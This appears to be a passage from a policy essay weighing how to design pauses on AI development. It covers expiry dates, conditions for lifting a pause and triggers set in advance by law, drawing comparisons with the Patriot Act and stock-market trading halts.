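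An expiry date is the simplest safeguard for a pause, because the pause then ends unless its supporters win another vote. New Humanist criticises the European Union's AI Act for requiring periodic reviews without setting an expiry date. But legislators can renew a measure out of habit. Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then extended some of them until 2020. An expiry date can also come too early, as the end of the six-month pause would have.

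White distrusts deadlines in general, because they narrow politics to whatever people can measure and finish in time. In *Democracy in an age of emergencies*, a review of a later book by White, Mills (2025) replies that targets give people something to organise around, and that people who try to pursue everything may get nothing done. Mills seems to have the better argument about expiry dates, because an expiry date obliges people to have the debate and leaves the answer open.

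Conditions for ending a pause make its length depend on evidence instead of a fixed date. They suit a danger whose timing nobody can predict, and they prevent a pause from lapsing just before researchers solve the problem. But conditions can be impossible to meet, such as the data-centre bill's requirement that AI displace no workers, or so vague that whoever interprets them decides when the pause ends. If that body never has to report to a legislature, a pause that began in haste could continue without much deliberation.

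Agreeing on a trigger in advance avoids a rushed decision to start a pause. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% before the last part of the trading day. Traders know the rule, everyone can see the index, the exchanges have the power to stop trades, and the halt ends automatically. AI has no comparable measure, as Anthropic found with its capability thresholds. A company that writes its own trigger can rewrite it, as Anthropic did, so a trigger set by law would be more credible.

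These safeguards work better together. Legislators could define the trigger now, after normal hearings, limit the halt it starts to a few months, and require a new vote to extend it. They would deliberate before the halt and have a reason to deliberate again during it. Amodei's proposed wait after each much stronger model is close to this, except that an agency could extend it, which keeps the decision with experts.

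Governments could put the same limits on measures meant to win a race. If they suspended safety rules because China was close behind, they could state how large a lead over China would bring the rules back, and let the suspension lapse unless legislators renewed it. The proposed bar on state AI laws was to expire after ten years, but anyone who expects powerful AI soon would think that far too long to wait for a review.
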